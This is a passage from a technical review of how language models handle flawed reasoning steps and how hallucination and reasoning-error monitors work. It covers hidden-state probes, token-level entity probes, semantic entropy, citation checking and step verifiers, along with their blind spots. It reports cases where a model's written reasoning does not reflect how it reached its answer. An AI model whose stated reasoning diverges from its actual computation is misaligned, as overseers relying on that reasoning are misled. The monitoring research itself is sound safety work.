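More maths training may not be enough to help a model recover from flawed reasoning. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a small model on 500 competition problems. It then solved 19% of problems that began with a flawed step, compared with 20% before training. Including flawed openings in the training raised this to 24% without reducing accuracy on problems without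 them. With only 100 test problems, chance could explain a difference of that size.

### How reliable the labels are

The split between correction and bypass is much less certain than the propagation figures. Jia and Mu used a language model to label the continuations and tried four versions of its instructions. Among continuations that reached the right answer, the share labelled as bypass ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the instructions. The number of propagated errors stayed the same because it depended on the final answer.

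Some cases are hard to classify under any instructions. In one, the damaged step gives the value of "not(True)" as True, but the model then uses the correct value, False, without comment. It may have detected and rejected the error, or the error may never have affected its calculation.

Two people also labelled 500 continuations. They agreed with each other on 97.4%, but their verdict matched the published label on only 76%. In most of the mismatches, the published label was "correction", but the two people saw no sign that the model had responded to the error. Silent bypass is therefore probably more common on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard than the table shows. On GSM8K, the two people agreed with nearly all the published labels.

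The 40.9% propagation rate for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high, because the scoring software sometimes marked correct answers wrong when they were words or option letters. The two people who checked a small random sample found propagation in 24% of BIG-Bench Hard cases, 15% of MMLU cases and none of the GSM8K cases. The tasks rank in the same order in this sample, but the differences between them are smaller.

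### Conflicting results on easy maths

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found far more error propagation on GSM8K. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, a larger model introduced an error, and the original model then finished the solution. Accuracy fell from 90.8% to 12.1% for Gemma 2 27B, a larger relative of the model Jia and Mu tested, and from 96.4% to 43.1% for Llama 3.3 70B. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell only to 89.3%.

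The tests differ in ways that may explain part of this gap. A hundred tokens can cover much of a short GSM8K solution. Silver's edits could also change the meaning of a key phrase, such as "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5", whereas swapping an operator may leave the correct result in place. But even the changed numbers in Jia and Mu's test propagated only 8.6% of the time, so the type of edit can't explain the whole gap. The 3.9% rate shouldn't be treated as typical of easy maths.

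Silver's results also complicate the link between a problem's difficulty and the effect of damaged reasoning. Gemma 2 27B kept 44% of its original score on the harder MATH-500 but only 13% on GSM8K. Damage to the first 100 tokens may matter less in a longer solution because the model has more room to recover.

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave newer models partial GSM8K solutions that contained a wrong sum. Accuracy fell by 58 points for Ministral 3B and 56 for Gemma 3 4B, but by only seven for GPT-5.2 and not at all for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. In one problem, the supplied solution gave 42 + 14 as 54, and GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 and answered 27. Nothing in its text suggested a problem, contrary to the common expectation that inference fails visibly. A reader could still find the error by checking the written sum.

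### Why surviving damage can mean little

A model that gives the right answer after its written reasoning is damaged may have reasoned well, or it may not have been using the damaged step. It might remember the answer to a published problem, work it out in its hidden states, or start again from the question. Jia and Mu point out that a high bypass rate is compatible with reliable internal computation. A high rate doesn't show that the model can detect and repair a mistake in a derivation it depends on.

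The written reasoning can even stay wrong to the end without affecting the answer. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted an arithmetic error at the start of the reasoning and let the model finish. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted step gives 3 + 4 as 6, and the model concludes in its reasoning that she makes $20. When it writes its answer, it adds the numbers again, gets 7 and correctly gives $18. Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did this on 55–78% of GSM8K problems.

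The researchers tested two simpler explanations. The models still recovered on newly written problems, so they weren't just remembering published answers. They also recovered in 41–67% of cases when the researchers hid the question and left only the damaged reasoning, so they weren't always starting again from the question. In the egg problem, the damaged reasoning still included the three eggs Janet eats and the four she bakes with, which was enough to redo the sum. A model can therefore use only part of what a chain contains.

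Phan and colleagues found that this kind of recovery was rare when the models made their own mistakes. When their own reasoning on GSM8K problems was wrong, the four models tested still gave a correct final answer only about 5–11% of the time. Models tend to make their own errors on problems that are hard for them, and whatever caused the mistake may still be there when they write the answer. They would rarely make an inserted error such as 3 + 4 = 6 themselves. Tests with inserted errors therefore probably overstate how well models recover in ordinary use.

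The format of the chain can also make a model look robust. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models complete GSM8K solutions that ended with a line stating the answer. Damage to the first or middle third had no effect on Qwen 2.5-3B, which scored 97–98%. Damage to the final third cut its accuracy to 21%. When Garcia removed the answer line first, the same damage to the final third lowered accuracy by only four points. With false reasoning and a correct answer line, the model scored 95%, so it was mostly copying the answer. With correct reasoning and a wrong answer line, it scored 40%. Larger models copied much less, and Qwen 2.5-32B followed the wrong line only 1% of the time.

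Jia and Mu's test avoids this problem because they delete everything after the damaged step, including the answer. But a chain can be useful as a whole even when no single step is essential. Without any chain, Qwen 2.5-3B answered only 6% of the questions correctly. With the answer line removed, damaging any one third of the solution still lowered its accuracy by no more than about six points.

### Telling robust inference from an unused chain

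A damage test needs a baseline without the chain. Garcia recommends going on only if the intact chain makes a clear difference:

$$\text{accuracy with the chain} - \text{accuracy with the question alone} > \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the smallest gain the tester would count as meaningful. For the second score, the model must answer immediately so that it can't write a new chain. If the two scores are close, an answer that stays the same when the chain is damaged is no evidence of how the model uses its reasoning. If the chain helps, the tester should remove any statement of the final answer and then damage each part of the chain in turn.

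The results need careful reading, item by item:

| Right without a chain? | After damage | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Right | The model may not need the chain |
| No | Right, and the text identifies the error | The model corrected it |
| No | Right, with no mention of the error | The model recalculated from the question or from undamaged steps |
| No | Wrong, with the answer that follows from the false step | The model used the step and propagated the error |
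| No | Wrong in some other way | The damage disrupted the model, which may not have used the false step |

Hiding the question helps with the third case. If the model then fails, it was probably relying on the question to recover. If it still succeeds, the undamaged steps contained enough to work out the answer. Newly written problems are safer for all these tests because the model can't have memorised them.

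It also helps to choose tasks that a model can't do without writing. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that, on "maximally serial" tasks, a model's accuracy depends entirely on the content of its chain. If the tester replaces the chain with unrelated text, accuracy has to fall to what the model could achieve without the chain, however it was trained. The MD5 calculation that Pai and Xian used is probably close to this kind of task, since each round needs the result of the one before. If a model still gets the right answer after such a chain is damaged, it must have repaired the error or redone the work in writing.

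The false steps should also resemble mistakes the model would make. Silver and colleagues suggest using wrong continuations that the model gives a high probability. A tester can also collect wrong reasoning chains from repeated attempts at the same problem, cut each one just after its first error and measure how often the model recovers.

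## Where to monitor for retrieval errors

A failed lookup rarely leaves a wrong step to inspect, so a monitor for retrieval errors has to use other signals, which may appear in four places.

| Where to monitor | When a warning can come | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the end of the question | Before the model answers | Almost none, once a probe exists |
| Tokens of a name or date | As the model writes them | Almost none for a simple probe, but the training labels are expensive |
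| Agreement across repeated samples | After the model has answered several more times | About ten extra answers per question, plus the work of comparing them |
| An outside source | After the answer | Several searches and calls to another model for each claim |

The last two don't require access to the model's weights.

### Before the answer

A model's hidden state at the end of a question may already show whether the model is about to make a mistake. Kazei tested this on three small models (Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B) using 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema.

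To build a probe of this kind, a researcher asks the model many questions with known answers and saves the hidden state at the last token of each question, at every layer. The researcher then labels each answer as correct, wrong or a refusal, and trains a classifier to predict the label from the saved state. In Qwen3-1.7B each state has 2,048 numbers, so a classifier with only 784 examples could easily memorise them. Kazei therefore reduced each state to its positions along the 16 directions in which the states varied most. If $z(h)$ holds those 16 numbers, the probe's estimate is

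$$P(\text{correct} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top z(h) + b)$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. Kazei trained the probe on four fifths of the questions, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every question had served as a test.

A high score on such a test doesn't show that the hidden state contains anything useful. Models usually fail on events that happened after their training data ended, so a classifier could predict many failures from the year in the question. To weaken the link between year and failure, Kazei included 153 questions on obscure older facts that were probably in the models' training data but that the models were likely to get wrong. For example, Qwen named the wrong winner of the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, which went to Rod Steiger.

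Kazei also trained four baseline classifiers that had no access to hidden states. One used the words of the question and another used simple features such as its length and any year it mentioned. The third added the subject, and the fourth also added a human label for whether the fact was well known, obscure or recent. What matters is how much the probe adds to the best of these:

$$\text{margin} = \text{accuracy of the best probe} - \text{accuracy of the best baseline}$$

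On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe correctly predicted whether an answer would be right 82.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for the best baseline and 70.0% for always predicting failure. The best baseline used the human label, which a monitor in ordinary use wouldn't have, and the probe beat the best of the other baselines by 4.5 points. On the obscure questions alone, the probe did 2.5 points worse than the best baseline. Small positive margins need some discounting, because Kazei took the probe's best result from 29 layers and the baselines' best from only four classifiers.

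The probes were better at telling upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers, by 7.4 points on Qwen and 16.3 on Gemma. On Llama the margin was 2.2 points, no more than the variation between test groups. This result is evidence about how refusals arise, but it has limited value for a monitor, because users can already see a refusal and what they need is a warning about false answers.

For that purpose, Llama turned out to be the most promising of the three. Kazei repeated the correctness test on PopQA and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions, using samples in which half the answers were correct. These are the margins over the best baseline, in percentage points:

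| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, refusals left out | 20.8 | 17.7 |

The last row is the most relevant because Llama refused 63% of the PopQA questions, so a probe could score well by predicting refusals alone. Most of the probe's margin remained when refusals were excluded. Size doesn't explain Llama's advantage, since the larger Qwen3-4B had a margin of only 5.8 points on PopQA. Kazei suggests that Llama's training may explain it, because the developers taught the Llama 3 models to refuse questions the models would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. However, the models differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested this explanation.

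Llama's probe also worked on unfamiliar question sets. When Kazei trained it on one set and tested it on another, it kept 81% of its advantage over always choosing the more common label. In the same test, the Qwen and Gemma probes did worse on average than that baseline. A developer can't assume that a probe that works on one model or kind of question will work on another.

A warning at this stage comes early enough for the system to run a search or withhold the answer. Pushing the model towards a refusal is less reliable. When Kazei did this to Qwen on questions it had answered wrongly, nearly every reply began like a refusal, typically with "As", but only about 30% became refusals and the rest gave an answer.

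A probe at the end of the question also gives just one score for the whole reply. If the reply is a biography with 50 names and dates, the score can't show which of them are wrong.

### As the model writes a name

A long answer needs a monitor that works token by token. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes one for invented names, dates and citations. The researchers chose these entities because each has a clear beginning and end, so a probe can score it immediately. A monitor for whole claims usually has to wait until the model finishes the sentence.

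They first prompted several models to write long answers full of specific details. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity and marked it as supported or not, and the researchers counted entities without enough evidence as false. They trained a probe to give each token $i$ a probability of belonging to a false entity, and scored each entity $s$ by its most suspicious token:

$$p_i = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b), \qquad \text{score}(s) = \max_{i \in s} p_i$$

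The hidden state $h_i$ comes from a layer about 95% of the way through the model. Taking the maximum makes sense because an error may be confined to a single token. In "born in 2002", for example, only the final digits may be wrong, and averaging over the phrase would weaken the error signal.

They also trained a stronger version with LoRA, which adds a small number of trainable weights to the model's layers. The table shows each monitor's AUC on Llama 3.3 70B. AUC is the probability that a monitor gives a random false item a higher score than a random true one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy, the comparison method, measures disagreement between repeated answers.

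| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths solutions | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes' results on the medical and maths tests are encouraging because their training included no examples of either. They outperform other methods less reliably on short answers. On trivia questions with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the simple probe reached an AUC of 0.92, below the 0.94 achieved using the uncertainty in the model's next-token probabilities.

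A monitor with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. When the LoRA probe's threshold was set to flag 10% of the true entities in long factual answers, the probe caught 72% of the false ones. In an answer with 90 true entities and ten false ones, it would flag about nine of the true ones and seven of the false ones, so more than half of its warnings would be mistaken.

Stopping the model at the first suspicious token also blocks many correct answers. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B without the monitor attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. With the monitor, the remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing false answers by a worthwhile amount also removed about half of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the monitor's probes aren't yet reliable enough for real products.

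The training labels contain errors as well. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude's label on 84% of them. In a test on Wikipedia passages with planted errors, the labelling process missed about a fifth of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. The probe may therefore be marked wrong on some entities it classified correctly, and vice versa.

A more basic limit is that a false statement can consist entirely of real entities. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy with the ImageNet paper. Failed lookups often produce such errors, and Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss them.

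The probes also worked on text from other models, usually with an AUC within 0.02 to 0.04 of their score on their own model's text. A company could therefore use an open model to monitor a closed one, though it would have to run every answer through the open model. This result also makes it harder to say what the probe detects. The model being probed didn't write the text, so the probe can't depend only on the internal uncertainty of the model that wrote it. It may use information stored in the probed model, or wording that tends to accompany invented details. A text-only classifier, like Kazei's baselines, would help to separate these possibilities, but Obeso and colleagues mainly compared their probes with measures of uncertainty.

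Training data matters at least as much as probe design. Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower in AUC on long answers than probes trained on long ones, regardless of how many short examples they had. LoRA also changes the model's outputs, so Obeso and colleagues recommend penalising such changes during training. With a suitable penalty, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B kept an AUC of 0.89 and the model's behaviour barely changed.

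Others have tried more elaborate probes. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the single linear formula with a small neural network and reports better detection at the level of tokens. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, used a sparse autoencoder to turn each of Gemma 2 9B's hidden states into a list of feature activities, $f(h)$. They then measured how far the list was from the average for true answers, $\mu_{\text{true}}$:

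$$E(h) = \lVert f(h) - \mu_{\text{true}} \rVert^2$$

True and false answers were about equally far from that average in the early layers, but false ones moved sharply away in the late layers. Chen and colleagues selected the 100 features, out of 131,072, that did most to favour the wrong token over the right one, and trained a probe on them. They report better detection than earlier methods on two question sets. Selecting these features requires examples with known right and wrong answers, so a developer would have to check that the same 100 work on other kinds of error.

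### When repeated answers disagree

Someone without access to hidden states can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, which Simhi and colleagues used as one of their measures of certainty, compares the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model or a smaller model trained for that task. They then calculated

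$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \ln p(c \mid x)$$

In the simplest version, $p(c \mid x)$ is the share of answers to question $x$ that fall in group $c$. For ten answers, the entropy is 0 if they all mean the same thing, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.30 if all ten differ in meaning.

In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked several times which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. It sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Semantic entropy detects this kind of error well. Its average AUC over 30 combinations of models and tasks was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated on exact wording and 0.69 for a probe on the model's final hidden state. The probes that Obeso and colleagues later trained on individual tokens outperformed semantic entropy, but they needed thousands of labelled answers. Semantic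 entropy needs none, so it is still attractive for a new subject.

The method's grouping of answers by meaning can cause false alarms. In one case, a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" on some attempts and "1 October 1998" on others. Both were right, but the method treated them as different meanings and marked the answer as doubtful.

Long answers take much more work to check. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies into separate claims, wrote questions that each claim should answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. A biography with 50 claims and two questions per claim would require 300 extra answers, whose meanings would then have to be compared.

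The main weakness of semantic entropy is that it can't detect an error that the model repeats. A model that gives the same false birthplace ten times scores 0, exactly like a model that gives the true one ten times. Farquhar and colleagues are clear about this. They designed the method for what they call confabulations, meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. (Kim and colleagues used the same word for nearly the opposite, errors that no rewording corrected.)

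Rewording the question between samples should help with some repeated errors, because many confident errors disappear when the prompt changes. It won't help with a stored falsehood that the model repeats under every wording.

### What a good average can hide

Simhi and colleagues tested how well several kinds of monitor caught confident errors in particular. Two of the monitors relied on the model's certainty, one by counting different answers across samples and the other by averaging the probabilities of whole answers. Others used special prompts, including one that asked the model to reflect on its answer. They also trained a linear probe on hidden states from layer 15. For each monitor, they calculated

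$$\text{share caught} = \frac{|M \cap C|}{|C|}$$

where $C$ is the set of confident errors on facts the model had shown it could recall, and $M$ is the set of errors the monitor caught.

The certainty-based monitors did well on errors in general but much worse on confident ones, and the prompts did worst. The probe's score barely fell on confident errors, and including more of these errors in its training data raised the score by a few points. A similar probe lost less than five points when trained on one style of prompt and tested on another.

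Certainty-based monitors did poorly partly because the researchers chose errors that the model was certain about. The probe's result is more informative because the selection didn't guarantee it. However, the test excludes stored falsehoods. A probe may do worse on those, because retrieving a falsehood could look much the same inside the model as retrieving a truth.

An invented example shows how an average can mislead. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which 70 are uncertain and 30 confident. A monitor catches 90% of the uncertain errors and 10% of the confident ones:

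| | Errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 70 | 63 | 7 |
| Confident | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| All | 100 | 66 | 34 |

The monitor catches 66% of all errors, but 27 of the 34 errors it misses are confident. Confident errors therefore rise from 30% of all errors to 79% of those that reach the user. Someone who learns to trust unflagged answers will find no sign of doubt in most of the errors that remain.

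Now suppose a probe catches 60% of both kinds. It would find 60 errors, fewer than the first monitor, but it would catch 18 confident ones instead of three. If the two monitors failed independently, using both would catch about 86 of the 100 errors, including 19 of the 30 confident ones. However, real monitors are unlikely to fail independently, and using both would also produce more false alarms than using either alone.

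### Checking against an outside source

A search can expose a false answer even when the model is confident, because the evidence comes from outside the model. Many products let the model search before it answers. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested how far this helps in *HalluHard*. They wrote or collected 950 questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and had another model ask two follow-up questions in each conversation. On every topic except programming, the tested models had to cite a source for each factual claim.

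The researchers checked each citation for two kinds of failure. In a reference failure, the source doesn't exist or the model has described it wrongly. In a content failure, the source doesn't support the claim. For example, a model cited the real paper behind SimpleQA but described the test as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", whereas the paper requires answers that don't change over time. Here are the failure rates on the research questions:

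| Model | Reference failures | Content failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Searching removed most of the false references, but the models still often attached unsupported claims to real ones. Fan and colleagues give the likely reason that titles appear all over the web, while a paper's details may appear only in its full text, often in a PDF that the models couldn't open from a link.

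Across all four subjects, search cut the average failure rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2. But with search, Opus made slightly more errors on programming questions (29.0% against 25.7% without it), and GPT-5.2 made slightly more on legal ones (35.6% against 33.5%). Newer models may do better, but it is worth testing whether any model correctly reports the sources it finds.

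A claim counts as a failure in these rates if the cited source doesn't support it, even if the claim is true and another source would. The questions are also skewed towards specialised details, so the rates are probably much higher than in everyday use.

Fan and colleagues' method for checking citations could also serve as a monitor. A language model extracts each claim and searches for evidence up to five times. It opens web pages and PDFs, selects the 1,500 or so most relevant words, and checks whether the source exists and supports the claim. On about 120 claims from research answers, the method agreed with two human checkers on 97.0% of the references and 87.9% of the content. A method using only the extracts on search-result pages agreed on 81.8% of the content. The two human checkers agreed with each other on 92.5%, so judging support is hard even for careful readers.

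Their checks took about ten hours because they had to understand the papers first. The automatic searches for ten answers cost around 11 cents, and the judging model accounted for the rest of the expense. Automatic checking is cheap enough for a legal brief or a medical summary, but probably too slow to run on every sentence of a live conversation.

In a long conversation, checking references after each reply could stop a false one from becoming part of the material the model works from. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first reply appeared again in later replies.

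Fan and colleagues also compared obscure facts with invented ones in 350 short questions. The models made things up more often about real but little-known artworks or papers than about nonexistent ones, where they more often declined to answer. The recognition features in Gemma and Claude suggest that a faintly familiar name may be enough to stop a model from declining. A search is also most likely to find little evidence when a fact is obscure, and a monitor that finds nothing should report that instead of treating the claim as confirmed.

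### Deciding what to check

Checking sources takes the most resources of any option, so a developer might reserve it for some answers. Choosing those answers by content as well as by uncertainty is safer, because checking only uncertain answers would miss the 27 confident errors in the invented example. Citations, exact dates and facts about little-known people are worth checking even when the model's confidence is high, and so is anything that a probe flags.

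Developers should also check a random sample of the answers that no monitor flagged, since this is the only way to find out how many errors get through. If 2,000 answers pass and a check of 200 finds six false ones, about 60 of the 2,000 are probably false. Asking the model those six questions again would show how many of the six are confident errors, which are the most useful training examples for the next probe.

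## Where to monitor for reasoning errors

A slip in the thirtieth step of a calculation doesn't exist yet when the model finishes reading the question, whereas the cause of a wrong answer about someone's birthplace is usually already present. Suppose a model solves a problem on six attempts out of ten. Its hidden state at the end of the question is the same on every attempt, so a probe that reads this state has to give all ten attempts the same score. The score can indicate that the problem is risky, but not which attempts will fail.

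Evidence of a reasoning error appears only later, in the model's written steps, in the hidden states behind them, in disagreement with other attempts, or in a result that fails a test.

### What the question alone can predict

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained a probe of this kind on trivia questions for each of six models with 7 to 70 billion weights, then tested whether it could predict if the model would answer other kinds of question correctly. The table shows the lowest and highest AUC among the six models. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

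| Questions | Lowest AUC | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| New trivia questions | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Simple sums, such as 5 plus 2 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GSM8K maths problems | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The probe worked on most factual questions but was close to useless on GSM8K. Arithmetic alone can't be the reason, because the probe predicted success on simple sums about as well as on facts. GSM8K problems, unlike simple sums, need several steps. The model's hidden states still contain some warning of errors on these problems, since probes trained on GSM8K questions did reasonably well on new ones. A developer who wants warnings about problems like these has to train the probe on them.

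Even then, the warning seems to weaken as the model does more of its work after reading the question. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on maths questions to predict whether the most common of five answers from GPT-OSS-20B would be right. GPT-OSS-20B is an open model with three levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | AUC, linear probe | AUC, small neural network |
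|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The neural network's recovery at high effort suggests that some of the information was still there in a form that a linear probe can't detect. These figures are averages over three test sets. Small differences mean little because one of the sets, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems.

A good AUC may also show only that a probe can recognise hard problems. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, makes this precise. AUC compares right attempts with wrong ones, and each such pair comes either from one problem or from two different problems. If $\lambda$ is the share of pairs that come from the same problem, then

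$$\text{AUC} = \lambda\,\text{AUC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{between}}$$

A score based only on the question is the same for every attempt at a problem, so its within-problem AUC is exactly 0.5. In a study with one attempt per problem, $\lambda$ is zero, and the result can't show whether a probe detects anything about the attempt itself.

In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) had Qwen3-8B attempt 1,500 maths problems once each. A probe on the model's hidden states predicted success with an AUC of 0.84 after only four tokens of reasoning. However, the model solved 85% of the easy problems and 32% of the hard ones, so the probe could have predicted failure well by detecting difficulty. David also tested the two groups separately and found AUCs of 0.77 and 0.72, but difficulty varies within each group too, so these tests don't rule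 out that explanation.

Bulut repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using data with 256 attempts at each problem. After four tokens, the probe's AUC was 0.849 across problems but 0.496, no better than chance, among attempts at the same problem. A probe trained to compare attempts at the same problem reached only 0.556 after 32 tokens. In a separate set of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions, Bulut predicted each outcome using only the model's other attempts at the problem, not the question or the solution, and got an AUC of 0.873.

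A monitor needs access to the model's attempt to catch a reasoning error, but predicting a question's difficulty beforehand is still useful for deciding how much effort to spend on it. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to send each question to one of several models, and matched the best single model on the MATH benchmark at up to 70% lower cost.

### Checking each written step

A process reward model, or step verifier, gives each written step a score or a verdict. The simplest way to locate a mistake is to take the first step whose score falls below a threshold. Developers get training labels for these models in three main ways:

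- **Human labels:** people mark each step as right or wrong, which is expensive.
- **Repeated continuations:** a model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the label depends on how often it reaches the right answer.
- **Planted errors:** developers insert mistakes into correct solutions, so they know where the mistakes are.

Labels from continuations are easy to produce, but Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hard2Verify* that they show whether a step could still lead to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. Models often recover from a false step or bypass it, so these labels can mark a false step as good. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that a verifier trained on inferred labels was very poor at locating errors, and that real step labels were particularly important for this.

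Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, combined planted errors with difficult examples from PRM800K, a large set of human-labelled steps. Before each verdict, their verifier writes a short analysis of whether the step agrees with earlier ones, whether later steps use it properly, whether it is valid in itself and whether it still helps answer the original question. The verifier also receives its own verdicts on the earlier steps.

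The verifier misplaces far fewer errors when it can see the later steps. Without them, a test version found the first error in 49.2% of cases and put it in the wrong place in 37.6%. With them, wrong placements fell to 15.7%. The researchers attribute this largely to detours that look like mistakes until the model uses them. Because the verifier needs a finished solution, it can't stop a model right after an error unless the software first generates the remaining steps.

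The usual test for step verifiers is ProcessBench, which contains maths solutions with the first wrong step marked, along with some fully correct solutions. If $a$ is the share of faulty solutions in which the verifier finds the exact first error, and $b$ is the share of correct solutions it accepts, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A verifier that accepts everything has $b = 1$ but $a = 0$, and scores zero. Here are some results, as percentages:

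| Verifier | Source of step training | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | Repeated continuations | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human labels | 56.5 |
| GPRM-14B | Planted errors, then hard human-labelled examples | 75.8 |
| o1-mini | None; prompted to find the error | 87.9 |

The verifiers start from different models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Still, a general reasoning model from 2024 beat GPRM, a specialised verifier published in November 2026, though GPRM is probably much smaller. Performance is also lower outside maths. GPRM-14B found the earliest error in 54% of records of AI agents doing household, shopping and research tasks.

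### Error location in reasoning models

With training in long reasoning, general models have become much better at finding mistakes. Von Recum and colleagues tested this on BIG-Bench Mistake, in which a model has to locate the first wrong step in a chain of thought. The table gives the percentage of errors located correctly.

| Model | Closing brackets | Logical deduction | Multistep arithmetic | Tracking swapped objects | Sorting words |
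|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17.1 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 62.3 | 35.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35.8 | 25.0 | 78.3 | 86.8 | 29.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 56.5 | 65.6 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 59.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.5 | 78.3 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 50.7 |
| o3 | 88.7 | 82.7 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 64.3 |

Accuracy at locating errors in multistep arithmetic rose from 44.0% for GPT-4, which has no such training, to 91.0% for o3. Phi-4-reasoning-plus matched o3 with only 14 billion weights. But the gains are uneven across tasks. The distilled Llama was worse than GPT-4 at logical deduction and word sorting, and even o3 located only 64.3% of the word-sorting errors. A developer can't assume that a model that checks arithmetic well will check other kinds of steps equally well.

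These exercises are short, and the gaps in verifiers' performance are much larger on harder material. For *Hard2Verify*, mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad-level problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, scored 37.3 at finding the first error, while GPT-5 scored 69.7. The weaker verifiers failed mainly because they marked nearly every step as correct, so their approval of a step was almost no evidence that it was right. GPT-5 did much better, at 89.5, when it only had to decide whether a solution contained an error.

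Long proofs are easier to check in pieces. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite each proof as a set of small modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then check each module separately. In one olympiad solution, an early result established that a set couldn't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The checker found this unsupported inference when it had the lemma and the earlier result side by side.

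One run of this method with GPT-5.5 found 66% of the 24 errors that referees had identified in 16 research-level proofs. When the model read each whole proof at once, it found 54%, or about three fewer errors. In both cases, roughly three quarters of the warnings were justified. On 100 published mathematics papers with errors that their authors later corrected, a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, still missed about 40% of the known errors after eight runs.

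Verifiers can appear more accurate when they judge whole proofs, but the evidence is mixed. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), which tests models on theoretical computer science, reports that its automatic verifier agreed with human experts more than 90% of the time. However, *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) found that frontier models missed critical errors in advanced proofs, and *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found considerable room for improvement across 20 models.

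### What a step check can't settle

A flawed step doesn't always produce a wrong answer. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models reviewed nemotron-3-super's solutions to AIME 2026 problems. Of these solutions, 80% had the right answer. The panel flagged an average of 4.86 defects per solution with a wrong answer and 0.99 per solution with a right one. At these rates, in 100 solutions the panel would flag about 97 defects in the 20 with wrong answers and 79 in the 80 with right answers. Nearly half of the flagged defects would therefore be in solutions with the right answer. Counting only defects that the panel called fatal would reduce that share to about 23%.

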